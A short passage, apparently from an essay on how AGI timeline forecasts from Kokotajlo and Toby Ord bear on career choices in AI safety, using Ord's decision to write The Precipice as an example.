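| Kokotajlo with 50% Laplace | 32% | 68% | 1.5 times |
| Ord | 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |

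Ord adds that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later. This makes immediate projects more valuable, and he thinks the current neglect sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But he also says a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

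When Toby Ord began *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he wasn't sure he should write it, because he thought AGI might arrive too soon. He had time to finish it, and he now counts it among the best things he has done. For someone who accepts Kokotajlo's forecast, giving Laplace's rule a 20 percent weight would change whether to write such a book only if the book were between 1.9 and 2.3 times as valuable as the alternative.
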